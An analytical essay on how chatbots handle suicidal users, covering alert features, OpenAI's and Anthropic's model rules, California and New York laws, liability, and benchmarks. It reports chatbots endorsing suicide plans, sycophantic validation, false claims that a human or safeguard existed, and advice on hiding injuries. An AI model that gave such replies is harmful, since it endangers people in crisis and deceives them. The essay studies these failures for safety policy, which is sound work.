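A general chatbot does not start out in any of these roles. Someone who asks it for a recipe has not sought counselling, and the company should not treat them as a patient. But once a user has disclosed a suicide plan, the chatbot's role seems closest to that of a crisis-line volunteer. Both talk to strangers remotely, often at night, and rely on training that someone else designed. Both can ask good questions without being qualified to diagnose anyone, and the company can provide a supervisor for the chatbot to turn to, as a volunteer would.

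If a chatbot were more like a friend, keeping Rottenberg's secret might look like misguided loyalty. If it were a therapist, OpenAI would owe users an assessment that a program might not be competent to make and that many of them never wanted. On the volunteer model, Harry's encouragement to seek help was a start, but it should also have asked about her plan, for which she had set a date, and kept returning to it. Telling someone else would come later, if at all. Operators who market a chatbot as a therapist can fairly be held to a higher standard. This applies less to OpenAI because Rottenberg created Harry herself, but ChatGPT did introduce itself to her as "your personal therapist", and the company could have prevented that.

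### The case against alerting anyone

Most alerts would concern people who were not about to die. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or 14,000 a week. ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users are about a ninth of the world's population, so at the average rate about 1,550 of them would die by suicide each week. Even if all 1,550 had disclosed a plan to ChatGPT that week, they would be about one in 870 of the 1.35 million users who show signs of planning or intent.

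How bad a false alarm is depends on what the alert leads to. If a sister phones someone who has a plan but would have survived the week, the call is hardly a mistake, since that person is still in serious distress. If the police break down the person's door, that probably is a mistake. So the evidence of danger should be much stronger for a police visit than for a message to a friend, and stronger for a message than for a question in the chat.

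Police visits can also do serious harm. When officers checked on Zane Shamblin in June 2025, they broke down his door. The Treatment Advocacy Center, an American group that campaigns for psychiatric treatment, estimated in 2015 that people with untreated serious mental illness were 16 times as likely as others to be killed when police approached or stopped them. A company also may not know where the user is, and may send officers to the wrong home. These are good reasons to make the police a last resort, but weaker reasons for never calling anyone when a user has described an attempt in progress.

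Privacy is easier to protect when the user chooses who will be told. An alert can also leave out what the user wrote, which matters when the conversation is about an affair, an abortion or the relative who would receive the alert. Teenagers' privacy is harder to protect, because the law generally lets parents decide who is told, and some parents are the cause of the distress. A reviewer who has read the conversation might notice that a parent is the cause, and a sensible system would let the reviewer contact another adult or a child protection service instead.

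Some people confide in a chatbot because it tells nobody, and this objection may have no full answer. Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapists. The most common reason was fear of consequences outside therapy, especially hospitalization. Reiley suspects that her daughter Sophie had the same fear. If Harry had been able to call her parents, Sophie might not have told it or anyone else about Thanksgiving.

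Still, confiding in a chatbot does limited good if nobody able to help ever finds out. Therapists cannot promise complete secrecy either, and many suicidal people talk to them anyway. A company can reduce the loss of candor by stating in advance exactly when it will tell someone, so that users can talk about passing thoughts without fearing a visit to their home. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, suggested to NPR that a trained person could join the conversation and ask whether they can help, without anyone in the user's life having to know. ChatGPT falsely told Shamblin that a person was about to join his conversation in this way.

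### What companies do now

Some laws now require chatbot operators to refer suicidal users to crisis services. OpenAI has gone further by introducing alerts to families and friends. In September 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. Later that month OpenAI introduced parental controls that alert parents to signs of acute distress, but only if their account is linked to the teenager's. The Florida Attorney General objects that OpenAI does not require the accounts to be linked.

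OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (7 May 2026) announced an optional feature for adults. A user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests "a serious safety concern", ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to do so in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason, includes none of the chat, and asks them to check in with the user.

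This design meets several of the objections. The user consents, a person checks for false alarms, and nobody sends the police. An hour might be fast enough, since Enneking allegedly gave details for hours and Shamblin's last conversation lasted more than four hours. But "serious safety concern" is a vague threshold, and OpenAI has not told NPR how many people have signed up.

The people in most danger may be the least likely to enrol. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, says in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) that people seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden on others. Rottenberg, who had instructed Harry to keep everything private, would probably have declined. Wilcox adds that a user can switch to another account, and that a contact who refuses the invitation may cause more hurt. But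 people in Whiteside's peer support groups, who had lived through suicidal crises, said they wanted to be able to choose someone in advance, while thinking clearly.

That is a reason to offer the feature to everybody at sign-up, as a doctor's office asks for an emergency contact. In September 2026 an NPR producer opened a new account and was not offered it. The feature did not work in voice conversations, though OpenAI said it was working on that. When the producer asked about it aloud, ChatGPT first replied that she might be thinking of another app. ChatGPT had also allegedly misinformed Enneking, by telling him about a safeguard that did not exist. OpenAI could correct such mistakes without reading anyone's messages or alerting anyone's family.

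## The Model Spec and California's SB 243: how companies and lawmakers write the rule

OpenAI can change an optional feature like Trusted Contact at any time. Firmer rules on what a chatbot may say to a suicidal user appear in the guidelines companies publish for their models and, since November 2025, in state law. These rules use different verbs, and one may allow a reply that another forbids.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

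OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version states that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm", wording that covers active encouragement and much of passive enabling. OpenAI placed the rule at the "root" level, the highest of five levels of authority, so neither users nor businesses that build on the model can switch it off.

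OpenAI's examples show that the meaning of "enable", which it did not define, depends on context. In one example, a user who has lost their job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy an ordinary household item. Naming a shop breaks the rule, though the same answer would be fine for someone doing repairs. The model must also respond to indirect remarks, such as a user saying that everyone would be better off without them.

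The same root rule gives the model a positive duty to tell the user that people care and can help, and to advise them to seek help immediately if they are in imminent danger. Most of the guidance on tone is at a lower level, which users can override. If this version had applied to Sophie Rottenberg, her instruction not to refer her to professionals could have stopped the model from gently suggesting therapy, but not from advising her to get urgent help.

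Under OpenAI's guidance, a chatbot should do more than give a suicidal user a helpline number. In one example, a user says they have let everyone down again and might kill themselves. The approved reply acknowledges the user's feelings before it gives the number. OpenAI rejects a reply that disclaims being a therapist and moves straight to a crisis line. It also rejects a cheerful list of things to live for and an attempt to change the subject. The model should also never "change or quit the conversation".

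Two later additions to the Model Spec address conduct that Adam Raine's family complained of. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 version added a root-level section against language that could isolate users from other people. In December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these, the model should refuse to take part in self-harm or help conceal harm, and should encourage teenagers to involve a parent or another trusted adult. Suggesting clothes to cover an injury, as ChatGPT allegedly did for Adam, would break the rule on concealment.

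On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values, including minimising harm, and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of what a model does. A test of consequences can cover more than a rule against encouraging or enabling suicide. Months of one-sided talk about Schopenhauer with a lonely teenager might fail it even if no single reply did either.

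In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged the old and new texts similar in philosophy and in practice, and found the "red-line principles" unchanged. But those principles concern dangers such as weapons and mass surveillance, not suicide, and the wording of the self-harm rule may have changed even if the philosophy is similar. The 2025 rule is therefore best read as OpenAI's position at that date.

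The revised text also gives more weight to human agency. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the model should warn people who are about to do something foolish and then let them do it. Without other limits, that would be a terrible policy for suicide. But OpenAI adds that a model should not treat its guess about what a user will eventually decide as a decision already made. OpenAI meant this to guard against paternalism, but it also counts against replies that treat a death as settled, such as an offer to draft a farewell letter.

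### Anthropic's constitution and usage policy

Anthropic's usage policy prohibits customers from using its chatbot, Claude, to facilitate, promote or glamorise suicide or self-harm. "Glamorise" covers some replies that "encourage" might not. For example, ChatGPT's alleged description of Seneca's death to Mathias Habib arguably made suicide look noble, though it did not urge him to do anything.

The policy applies to people who use Claude. Anthropic published a separate document for the model itself, a constitution, in January 2026. Its few absolute prohibitions are mostly against helping with catastrophes such as mass-casualty weapons, and none is about suicide. Claude is supposed to use judgment on that subject, within some fixed limits. Businesses that build on Claude cannot stop it from pointing users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk. Users can ask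 it to stop recommending professional help for personal struggles, but only if nothing suggests that they are in danger. Under that condition, Rottenberg's instruction would have stopped applying as soon as she said she was planning to kill herself.

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to lean towards respecting people's autonomy when they want help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to themselves. Suicide is legal, so a model that followed this passage alone could end up giving replies like those Zane Shamblin received. Anthropic clearly does not intend that, since it also asks Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing. But Claude has to weigh these considerations correctly every time, whereas a model under OpenAI's 2025 rule only has to recognise that a reply encourages suicide.

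Mowshowitz says OpenAI generally relies on rules of action, while Anthropic emphasizes character. A flat rule is easier to check because a court or a journalist can compare it with a transcript. Judgment should work better when a conversation drifts towards approval of suicide in small steps and no single reply breaks a rule.

### California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, and video game characters that cannot discuss mental health. Operators may let a companion chatbot engage with users only if they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing "suicidal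 ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish the protocol's details.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, giving the number of crisis referrals they issued and describing their protocols, without identifying users. They don't have to report how often their chatbots encouraged suicide. Anyone who suffers an injury because an operator violated the law can sue for an injunction, legal costs and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

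This central duty covers "suicide content" and does not use the word "encourage". "Suicide content" is much broader than encouragement and could include a history of Stoicism or a kind reply that discusses why the user wants to die. The reporting section makes this broad reading more plausible, because it requires operators to describe how they prohibit chatbot responses "about suicidal ideation or actions". A sensible court would probably not punish a company whose chatbot asked a user whether they were safe. But a cautious company lawyer who read the word "about" might advise the company to have its chatbot say as little as possible.

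New York's law on AI companions took effect before California's, on 5 November 2025. It applies to systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and continuing a dialogue about personal matters. The operator must have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation, and must refer the user to a crisis service when the system detects it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law does not require annual reports, as California's does, or give users their own right to sue.

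New York's law mainly requires a referral. A chatbot that displayed the 988 number and then told the user that dying made sense might comply, unless a court read "address" to exclude such a reply. ChatGPT gave Adam Raine many referrals, which shows how little such a rule can achieve by itself. It's also unclear whether the law's definition covers a general assistant like ChatGPT.

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed Assembly Bill 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, among other things. He objected that restrictions so broad might amount to a total ban for minors. Since a model's replies are partly random, a company can make encouragement very rare but can hardly show that it is impossible. Even a narrow duty not to encourage self-harm can therefore be demanding,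 depending on the level of care the law requires.

### A novelist asks for a scene

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a scene in which a character decides to die. The chatbot writes it, and the novelist then says that the character is herself.

| Rule | The scene alone | After she says the character is herself |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Acceptable if it gives no practical help | If the context suggests a real risk, respond supportively and stay in the conversation |
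| Anthropic | Acceptable if it doesn't glamorise suicide | Look for signs of danger and give emergency information if her life is at risk |
| California, SB 243 | Unclear, since a scene about suicide is literally "suicide content" | Show a crisis referral if her remark expresses suicidal thoughts |
| New York | No duty, since she has expressed nothing about herself | Make reasonable efforts to detect such thoughts and refer her |

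The scene by itself should be allowed. Novelists have long written about suicide, and a rule against it would suppress a lot of good fiction and prevent very little harm. The two state laws might not apply if the novelist is using a program sold only as a writing tool.

Her second message is ambiguous. She may be writing about a crisis she survived ten years ago, or she may be telling someone for the first time that she wants to die. Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and choosing the reply that would serve them best as a group. Here that favours asking her directly whether she is thinking about suicide now. A memoirist would lose a few seconds answering, while a woman in danger may badly need somebody to ask. In its 2025 rules on illegal activity, OpenAI told the model not to question users in order to decide whether to refuse them. Asking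 the novelist this question is different, because the purpose is to find out whether she is safe.

The chatbot wrote reasons for a character to die, and the novelist has just said that they apply to her. The scene encouraged nobody when it was written, but it may now read as an argument addressed to her. None of the four rules clearly requires the chatbot to take it back. A banner below the finished scene would satisfy the referral duties in both New York and California. A careful friend who had helped with the writing would tell her that they had made up the character's reasons and did not think those reasons were true of her.

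If she answers that the crisis is long past, the chatbot can keep helping, perhaps with a scene set the morning after. If she says she means to die tonight, it should stop writing the scene. The second message should carry even more weight if the user is a teenager. OpenAI lists suicide and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour among the subjects that need extra care with users under 18.

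### Whether liability makes chatbots worse

Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, and her student Ray Yeh argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that laws like California's will hurt the people they are meant to protect. They expect a company that may have to pay for any conversation later linked to a death to do whatever limits its legal exposure, either giving out the 988 number at any hint of distress or ending the conversation. They say some users will feel ashamed or dismissed, while others already know the number and came to the chatbot for something else. They point out that suicide prevention training puts trust and open conversation before a referral.

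Miers and Yeh have some evidence that people would lose a source of help. In a study of more than 1,000 Replika users, 30 said the app had helped them avoid suicide. In another study, 13% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice, and over 92% of those found it helpful. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide*, which endorses the argument, concedes that the Replika data are a few years old and self-reported. Neither figure shows how liability changes a company's behaviour. For that, Miers and Yeh point to social media companies, which responded to regulatory pressure by hiding or banning discussion of suicide, which pushed it to places with less oversight.

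SB 243 is less harsh than its critics describe. It lets people sue only for injuries that result from a violation, though Techdirt writes of liability for any provider whose conversation is later linked to harm. A company with a protocol may continue conversations about mental health, but Miers and Yeh make this condition sound like a ban on the topic when they write that companies must halt such conversations unless they have a protocol. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* criticizes the law for forcing characters to break character, and defends Nomi for staying in it. But the operator could show the required notice outside the story, as a message from the app, and it was a Nomi character, Erin, that told Al Nowatzki to kill himself. The critics also worry that companies will act defensively, and the law's broad phrase "suicide content" supports that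 worry better than its remedy does.

But a duty not to encourage suicide is much narrower than liability for every conversation that ends badly. Techdirt accepts something close to this duty, since it thinks we can reasonably expect chatbots not to encourage suicide or provide methods. The duty also avoids one of the critics' best arguments, because a company doesn't need to predict who will die to keep its chatbot from encouraging suicide. Expecting a company to make that prediction does seem unfair, since about half of the people who die by suicide deny any such intention to their doctors in the weeks or month before. The duty gives the company no reason to have its chatbot recite a helpline, because that would not excuse an encouraging reply.

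It still gives a company some reason to end conversations. If one reply in 100,000 to suicidal users is encouraging, a conversation of 300 replies has about a 0.3% chance of containing one, compared with 0.001% for a conversation that ends after one reply. If the company had to pay for every encouraging reply regardless of how careful it had been, ending the conversation early would be its safest course. Negligence law weakens this incentive, because a company that had tested its model, watched for failures and fixed them would have a defence when the model still produced a rare encouraging reply. A court could weaken it further by ruling that abandoning a user in danger is careless too, which fits OpenAI's own instruction never to quit the conversation.

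Lawsuits are expensive even when the company would win. In a reply to a reader's comment on its second article, Techdirt notes that a weak claim can force a small company to settle if it survives an early motion to dismiss. A narrow duty helps because the family would have to point to particular replies, which a judge could read at the start. It helps most in clear cases, such as ChatGPT telling Shamblin "You're just ready", where OpenAI should plainly have to answer the claim. The Daenerys character's "please do my sweet king" encourages suicide only in light of the whole conversation, so a judge could seldom dismiss a claim about such a line without hearing evidence. The duty can therefore be separated from wider liability in principle, but companies will still face some suits over innocent replies.

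Miers and Yeh would prefer a shield like Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Congress passed it after a court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated its message boards, which gave other services a reason not to moderate. Techdirt warns that companies could likewise have a reason not to try to help suicidal users. But a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product, not from another user. Section 230 also protects careless companies, not just those acting in good faith, as the reader who commented on Techdirt's article objected.

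Conditional protection from liability would serve the critics' purpose better. Lawmakers could protect a company that lets its chatbot talk openly about suicide and does not alert anyone, but withdraw the protection if the chatbot encourages suicide or helps plan it. The company would then face little legal risk from the frank conversations that Miers and Yeh value. Lawmakers would need another exception for false assurances like the one Joshua Enneking allegedly received.

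So far, legal pressure has not visibly stopped the large companies from improving their chatbots. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI reported that clinicians had found 39% fewer undesirable replies from its new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. OpenAI set its own standard for a good reply, and the lawsuit may not have prompted the work. Still, Techdirt concedes that new legislation hasn't stopped OpenAI or Google from improving their models. It worries more about small companies like Nomi's maker, which cannot afford years of litigation and may leave the market. Some of their users would then lose a companion they rely on, which is a real harm. But a company without the resources to keep its chatbot from urging people to die cannot offer it safely.

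## Tests and surveys: how often chatbots encourage, enable or help

A company accused of negligence can try to show that it tested its chatbot and that replies encouraging suicide were rare. How rare they are depends on which replies count as encouragement, and researchers have defined that differently.

### Four roles for a chatbot

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, collected 35,390 excerpts from screenshots that 10,149 users of the companion app Replika had posted on Reddit between 2017 and March 2023. Two researchers coded 2,000 excerpts by hand, and OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the rest using their definitions. On the hand-coded excerpts, GPT-4o's agreement with the researchers was 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 29% of all excerpts contained harmful behaviour by Replika. Self-harm and suicide accounted for 304 excerpts, just under 1%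 of the total.

The researchers then described four roles a chatbot can play in harmful behaviour, depending on who started the behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part.

| | Chatbot takes part directly | Chatbot influences the user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot started it | Perpetrator, for example by insulting the user | Instigator, by suggesting a harmful act or making it seem normal |
| User started it | Facilitator, by helping or joining in | Enabler, by endorsing the act or failing to discourage it |

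The scheme gives much weight to who raised the subject of suicide. Replika was an instigator when it told someone who wanted to go unnoticed that they "might as well kill yourself", and an enabler when it answered a user's stated wish to die with "LETS DO IT!!!" A chatbot that merely changed the subject in reply would also be an enabler, so the role covers both active encouragement and much of passive enabling. Conrad Roy and Zane Shamblin were both suicidal before anyone encouraged them, so Michelle Carter and ChatGPT would both count largely as enablers.

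Zhang and colleagues want the roles to guide decisions about responsibility. They assign the most responsibility to perpetrators, and suggest that the company may be liable for inadequate safeguards when a chatbot is a facilitator or enabler. A chatbot that called someone a failure would then be assigned more responsibility than one that cheered on a suicide, which seems backwards.

The difference between facilitators and enablers is also small. When a user wanted to drink heavily, Replika said it would be a pleasure to help, and the researchers counted this as facilitating. But Replika could not provide the alcohol, so its offer amounted to approval.

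The 1% figure is weak evidence of how often Replika encouraged suicide in ordinary use, because people post conversations that shock or amuse them, and some users deliberately tested Replika with violent scenarios. The excerpts also end in early 2023, several model generations ago.

### Twenty turns with an invented user

Researchers can simulate users instead of relying on what real users choose to post. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, a study for Singapore's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI. They wrote six personas, ranging from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. Each had one version with passive thoughts of suicide and another with an explicit plan. In each conversation, a language model played a persona for 20 turns with a chatbot that was publicly available in mid-2026. The researchers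 ran each version of each persona ten times on each of eight chatbot set-ups, for a total of 960 conversations.

Another model, GPT-5.4, checked each reply for nine "red flags". Three of them come close to active encouragement:

- agreeing that a hopeless or suicidal belief is true
- presenting suicide as peaceful, romantic or normal
- endorsing a specific plan or helping with preparations, such as a farewell message

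Giving practical instructions and minimising or deflecting a clear disclosure are two separate flags that fit passive enabling better. The other four are denying that the user is at risk, shaming the user, claiming to replace professional care, and setting the chatbot above human relationships.

The last column of the table adds up the three flags closest to encouragement, for personas with a plan.

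| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more red flags | Encouragement flags per conversation, planning stage |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% | 5.5 |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% | 5.1 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 9.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 1.9 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 0.3 |

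Liao and colleagues put Grok in the same high-harm group as the companion apps, but they differ in the last column. Most of Grok's flags were for taking the place of professionals or other people. That is bad for a person in crisis, but it is a different wrong from telling them that their plan makes sense. The friendliest Character.AI persona had the most encouragement flags, many more than the bully. A company that screened only for hostile language would miss most of this encouragement.

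Chatbots gave harmful replies even when they recognised the danger. Grok responded with appropriate seriousness often enough to pass the recognition test in 85% of its conversations, but 82.5% of its conversations contained five or more red flags. General chatbots that were better at recognising danger gave only slightly fewer harmful replies. In one conversation, Grok acknowledged the widow's wish to die, called the thought "honest, not bad", and invited her to come back at three in the morning if she couldn't sleep. The Character.AI therapist recognised that a middle-aged man was suicidal but mocked him for drinking.

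A chatbot can detect a crisis and still give a harmful reply. A company therefore cannot say that its chatbot was safe because it detected the crisis, and a harmful reply doesn't prove that the system missed it. Investigators have to look at detection and response separately.

The chatbots' responses also varied with the stage of the crisis. GPT-5.5's share of conversations with five or more flags fell from 23.3% to 10.0% when the persona had a plan, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Replika's average rose from 6 flags to 18. When the widow persona described her plan, Replika told her that it "sounds like a serene way to go". The companion apps gave a crisis referral in 17.9% of the planning conversations, compared with 96.7% for the general chatbots.

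These counts depend heavily on GPT-5.4, which labelled the replies. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the flags, but their review does not show how accurately GPT-5.4 applied them. At least one label looks doubtful. Grok told the 13-year-old persona that she was "allowed to cry and wish you could vanish", and gave her two crisis lines. GPT-5.4 marked this as validating a harmful belief, but the researchers' definition requires the chatbot to agree with the belief, and Grok only told her she was allowed to have a feeling. A few such errors would not close the gap between Replika and GPT-5.5, but they could easily change the order of two chatbots with similar scores. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, and the researchers want to repeat the labelling with other companies' models.

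The personas spoke in ways typical of Singapore, sometimes in the local variety of English, so a chatbot might respond differently to an American teenager. The personas were also more consistent than real people, who may joke, go silent or change their minds.

### From single questions to long conversations

Early tests mostly used single questions. In 2025 a team led by Ryan McBain at RAND, an American research institute, asked 13 clinicians to sort 30 questions about suicide by risk. The team put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, for 9,000 replies. None directly answered the riskiest questions, but how often they answered questions of intermediate risk did not follow the clinicians' ranking. The same year a Stanford team led by Jared Moore tested how models replied to messages that showed symptoms such as delusions and suicidal thoughts. The models replied inappropriately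 about a fifth of the time, while human therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time.

Both results are out of date because companies have since replaced the models. The RAND team also counted only whether a chatbot answered directly, so a cold refusal scored as safe, and a direct answer counted even if it didn't encourage suicide.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) scores the quality of the help instead. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations. For each conversation, a language model drafted a list of things a good reply should do, and the clinicians and counsellors revised the list and gave each item a weight from 1 to 20. A model's score is the weight of the items it satisfied, as a percentage of the total weight.

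The best of 25 models, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, the median model 71.4% and the worst 41.2%. Model replies that clinicians had revised scored 98.7%. Those replies began as drafts written from the same lists used for scoring, so their score shows that the lists are achievable but doesn't show how well a clinician would do without one.

The median model satisfied 94.5% of the weighted items about avoiding harmful content, but only 46.0% of those about calming the situation and 70.3% of those about practical routes to help. Recent general models therefore seem to meet the duty not to harm much better than the duty to help.

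In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every item for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one recommended step towards help. Only 5.5% of the conversations with a missed step offered no route to a human being, which is about 2% of all the conversations where the model fully recognised the crisis. Many of the missed steps were more specific, such as naming the right service for that person.

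Three language models did the scoring by majority vote. Rein and colleagues checked them against three clinicians on 75 conversations and found that the models agreed with the clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another.

Models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on conversations with several turns. Length may not explain the whole difference, because the conversations used different stories from the single messages. Nearly all the conversations had just three user messages, so they are also a poor guide to how models behave in one as long as Shamblin's last.

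To test longer conversations, Rein and colleagues had people try to provoke bad replies from one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, over about 40 exchanges. Eighteen of the 20 conversations contained at least one violation, most often sycophancy. Users can deliberately get around many safeguards. This kind of test shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen to someone who wasn't trying to cause it.

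*K-Bench* (2026) tested 33 models on 200 invented multi-turn conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and drug misuse, with some harmless conversations mixed in. It gives a more favourable picture of the leading models, which scored above 95 on its combined measure of risk. The grading model's verdicts matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of 6,751 items. Letting models reason for longer brought no average improvement, so doing this is unlikely to fix a chatbot that handles these conversations badly. The leading models score higher than in *DistressBench* partly because the two tests reward different things, and neither score is the percentage of suicidal users a model would respond to well.

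Real conversations are harder to obtain. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from their chatbot use. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample of 560. They confirmed 69 user messages that expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbot often acknowledged the person's feelings, but in a few cases it encouraged self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged them a third of the time.

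More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, which fits the growing approval in Shamblin's chats. But Moore and colleagues chose people who had come to harm and had no comparison group of safe users. If flattery is almost as common in harmless chats, it cannot by itself explain the harm.

### What OpenAI's percentages mean

OpenAI can see far more conversations than any outside researcher. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that in October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, who then numbered about 800 million, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 1.2 million people a week, fewer than NPR's 1.35 million because ChatGPT had fewer users in October 2025. Many of the same people are probably counted week after week, so multiplying by 52 would greatly overstate the number in a year.

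The estimate depends on OpenAI's software, which raises some false alarms and misses some people. OpenAI has not published enough to show which error is more common.

OpenAI also reported that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 complied with company guidelines in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the August version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people received a bad reply each week. A reply can also break the guidelines by being incomplete, without encouraging suicide.

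Software graded those replies too. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm from the new model than from GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used. The clinicians' grades are better evidence than the software's because they have relevant training, though OpenAI recruited them and chose the conversations.

OpenAI's 2026 results are harder to interpret. In May OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant gave 39% more safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases where the warning signs had appeared in an earlier, separate chat, but it did not give the starting level. A 39% rise could take a model from 36% to 50% safe responses, which would still be alarming, or from 65% to 90%. Liao and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 low scores for harm, which supports the claim that OpenAI has improved its models. But they tested one conversation at a time, so their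 results don't show how safely it responds when the warning signs came in an earlier chat.

### People who turned to a chatbot in a crisis

Surveys can record what people valued in these conversations, which a checklist may miss. In May and June 2025, Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis, only four of whom described being actively suicidal at the time. They also interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for support. Just over half reported suicidal thoughts in the past year.

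About 71% of the second group were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both, so most were not using chatbots only because they couldn't get care. When asked why they had turned to a chatbot, 62% said they didn't want to burden or worry another person, and 53% feared judgment or misunderstanding. Only 31% said professional help cost too much. About one in five were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant feared being hospitalized with nobody at home to look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease.

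Fears of judgment and of being a burden were also common in the smaller survey, although a third of its participants said they had no professional or friend available at the time. They had lower incomes and were describing a moment of crisis, often at night.

Most people in both surveys were glad they had the chatbot. In the smaller survey, 79% were satisfied with the conversation they described. Afterwards, 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to someone they knew. One called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" to the morning, when they could ring their therapist. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one, and one person grew frustrated with the repeated recommendations and went to sleep.

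In the larger survey, 75% of respondents often found the conversations helpful, and 3% often found them harmful. But 54% had at least once seen what Varadarajan and colleagues call harm-facilitating behaviour, meaning the chatbot normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an ungrounded belief. Among people who had actively thought of killing themselves in the past year, 67% had seen it, as had 19 of the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital. This category is much wider than encouraging suicide. Even so, people at higher risk reported more of this harm and about the same benefit, so a company that relied on average satisfaction would overlook the users it most needs to protect.

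Varadarajan and colleagues also asked people to rank six possible replies to a user who says they are thinking about suicide. The favourite was to acknowledge the person first and then show crisis resources. People were divided on connecting the user to a human immediately, with 22% ranking it first and 25% last. People with no recent suicidal thoughts clearly preferred replies that offered resources or a human, while those with several signs of high risk had almost no preference. A company that designs its response around what people outside a crisis want may lose the trust of people in one. Alerts could still be right, since someone in danger may not want the help they need.

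Both surveys depend on people's memory and interpretation of what the chatbot wrote. They also leave out everyone who died, and probably many people whose experience was so bad that they stopped using chatbots or would not want to describe it. The satisfaction figures are therefore likely to be too high, by an unknown amount.

### Whether a reply changed what someone did

None of this research shows that a chatbot's reply caused or prevented a suicide. Tests with invented users have no real outcome to measure. Real chat logs record what a person wrote, but usually not what they would have done after a different answer. The same problem makes it hard to prove causation in Adam Raine's death. Varadarajan and colleagues point out that no clinical test of a general chatbot has yet been shown to predict what happens to high-risk users.

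The surveys come closer to measuring how replies affect users, because they link replies to later actions. People whose chatbot had suggested talking to a friend or relative had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting a professional. But a chatbot may suggest a friend mainly to users who have already mentioned one, and those users would be more likely to call somebody anyway, so these results don't show that chatbots should recommend friends instead of helplines.

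The link between risk and harmful replies could also be causal in either direction. Bad replies may have made some people worse, and people who were already very unwell may have written darker messages and received darker answers, or read more into ambiguous ones.

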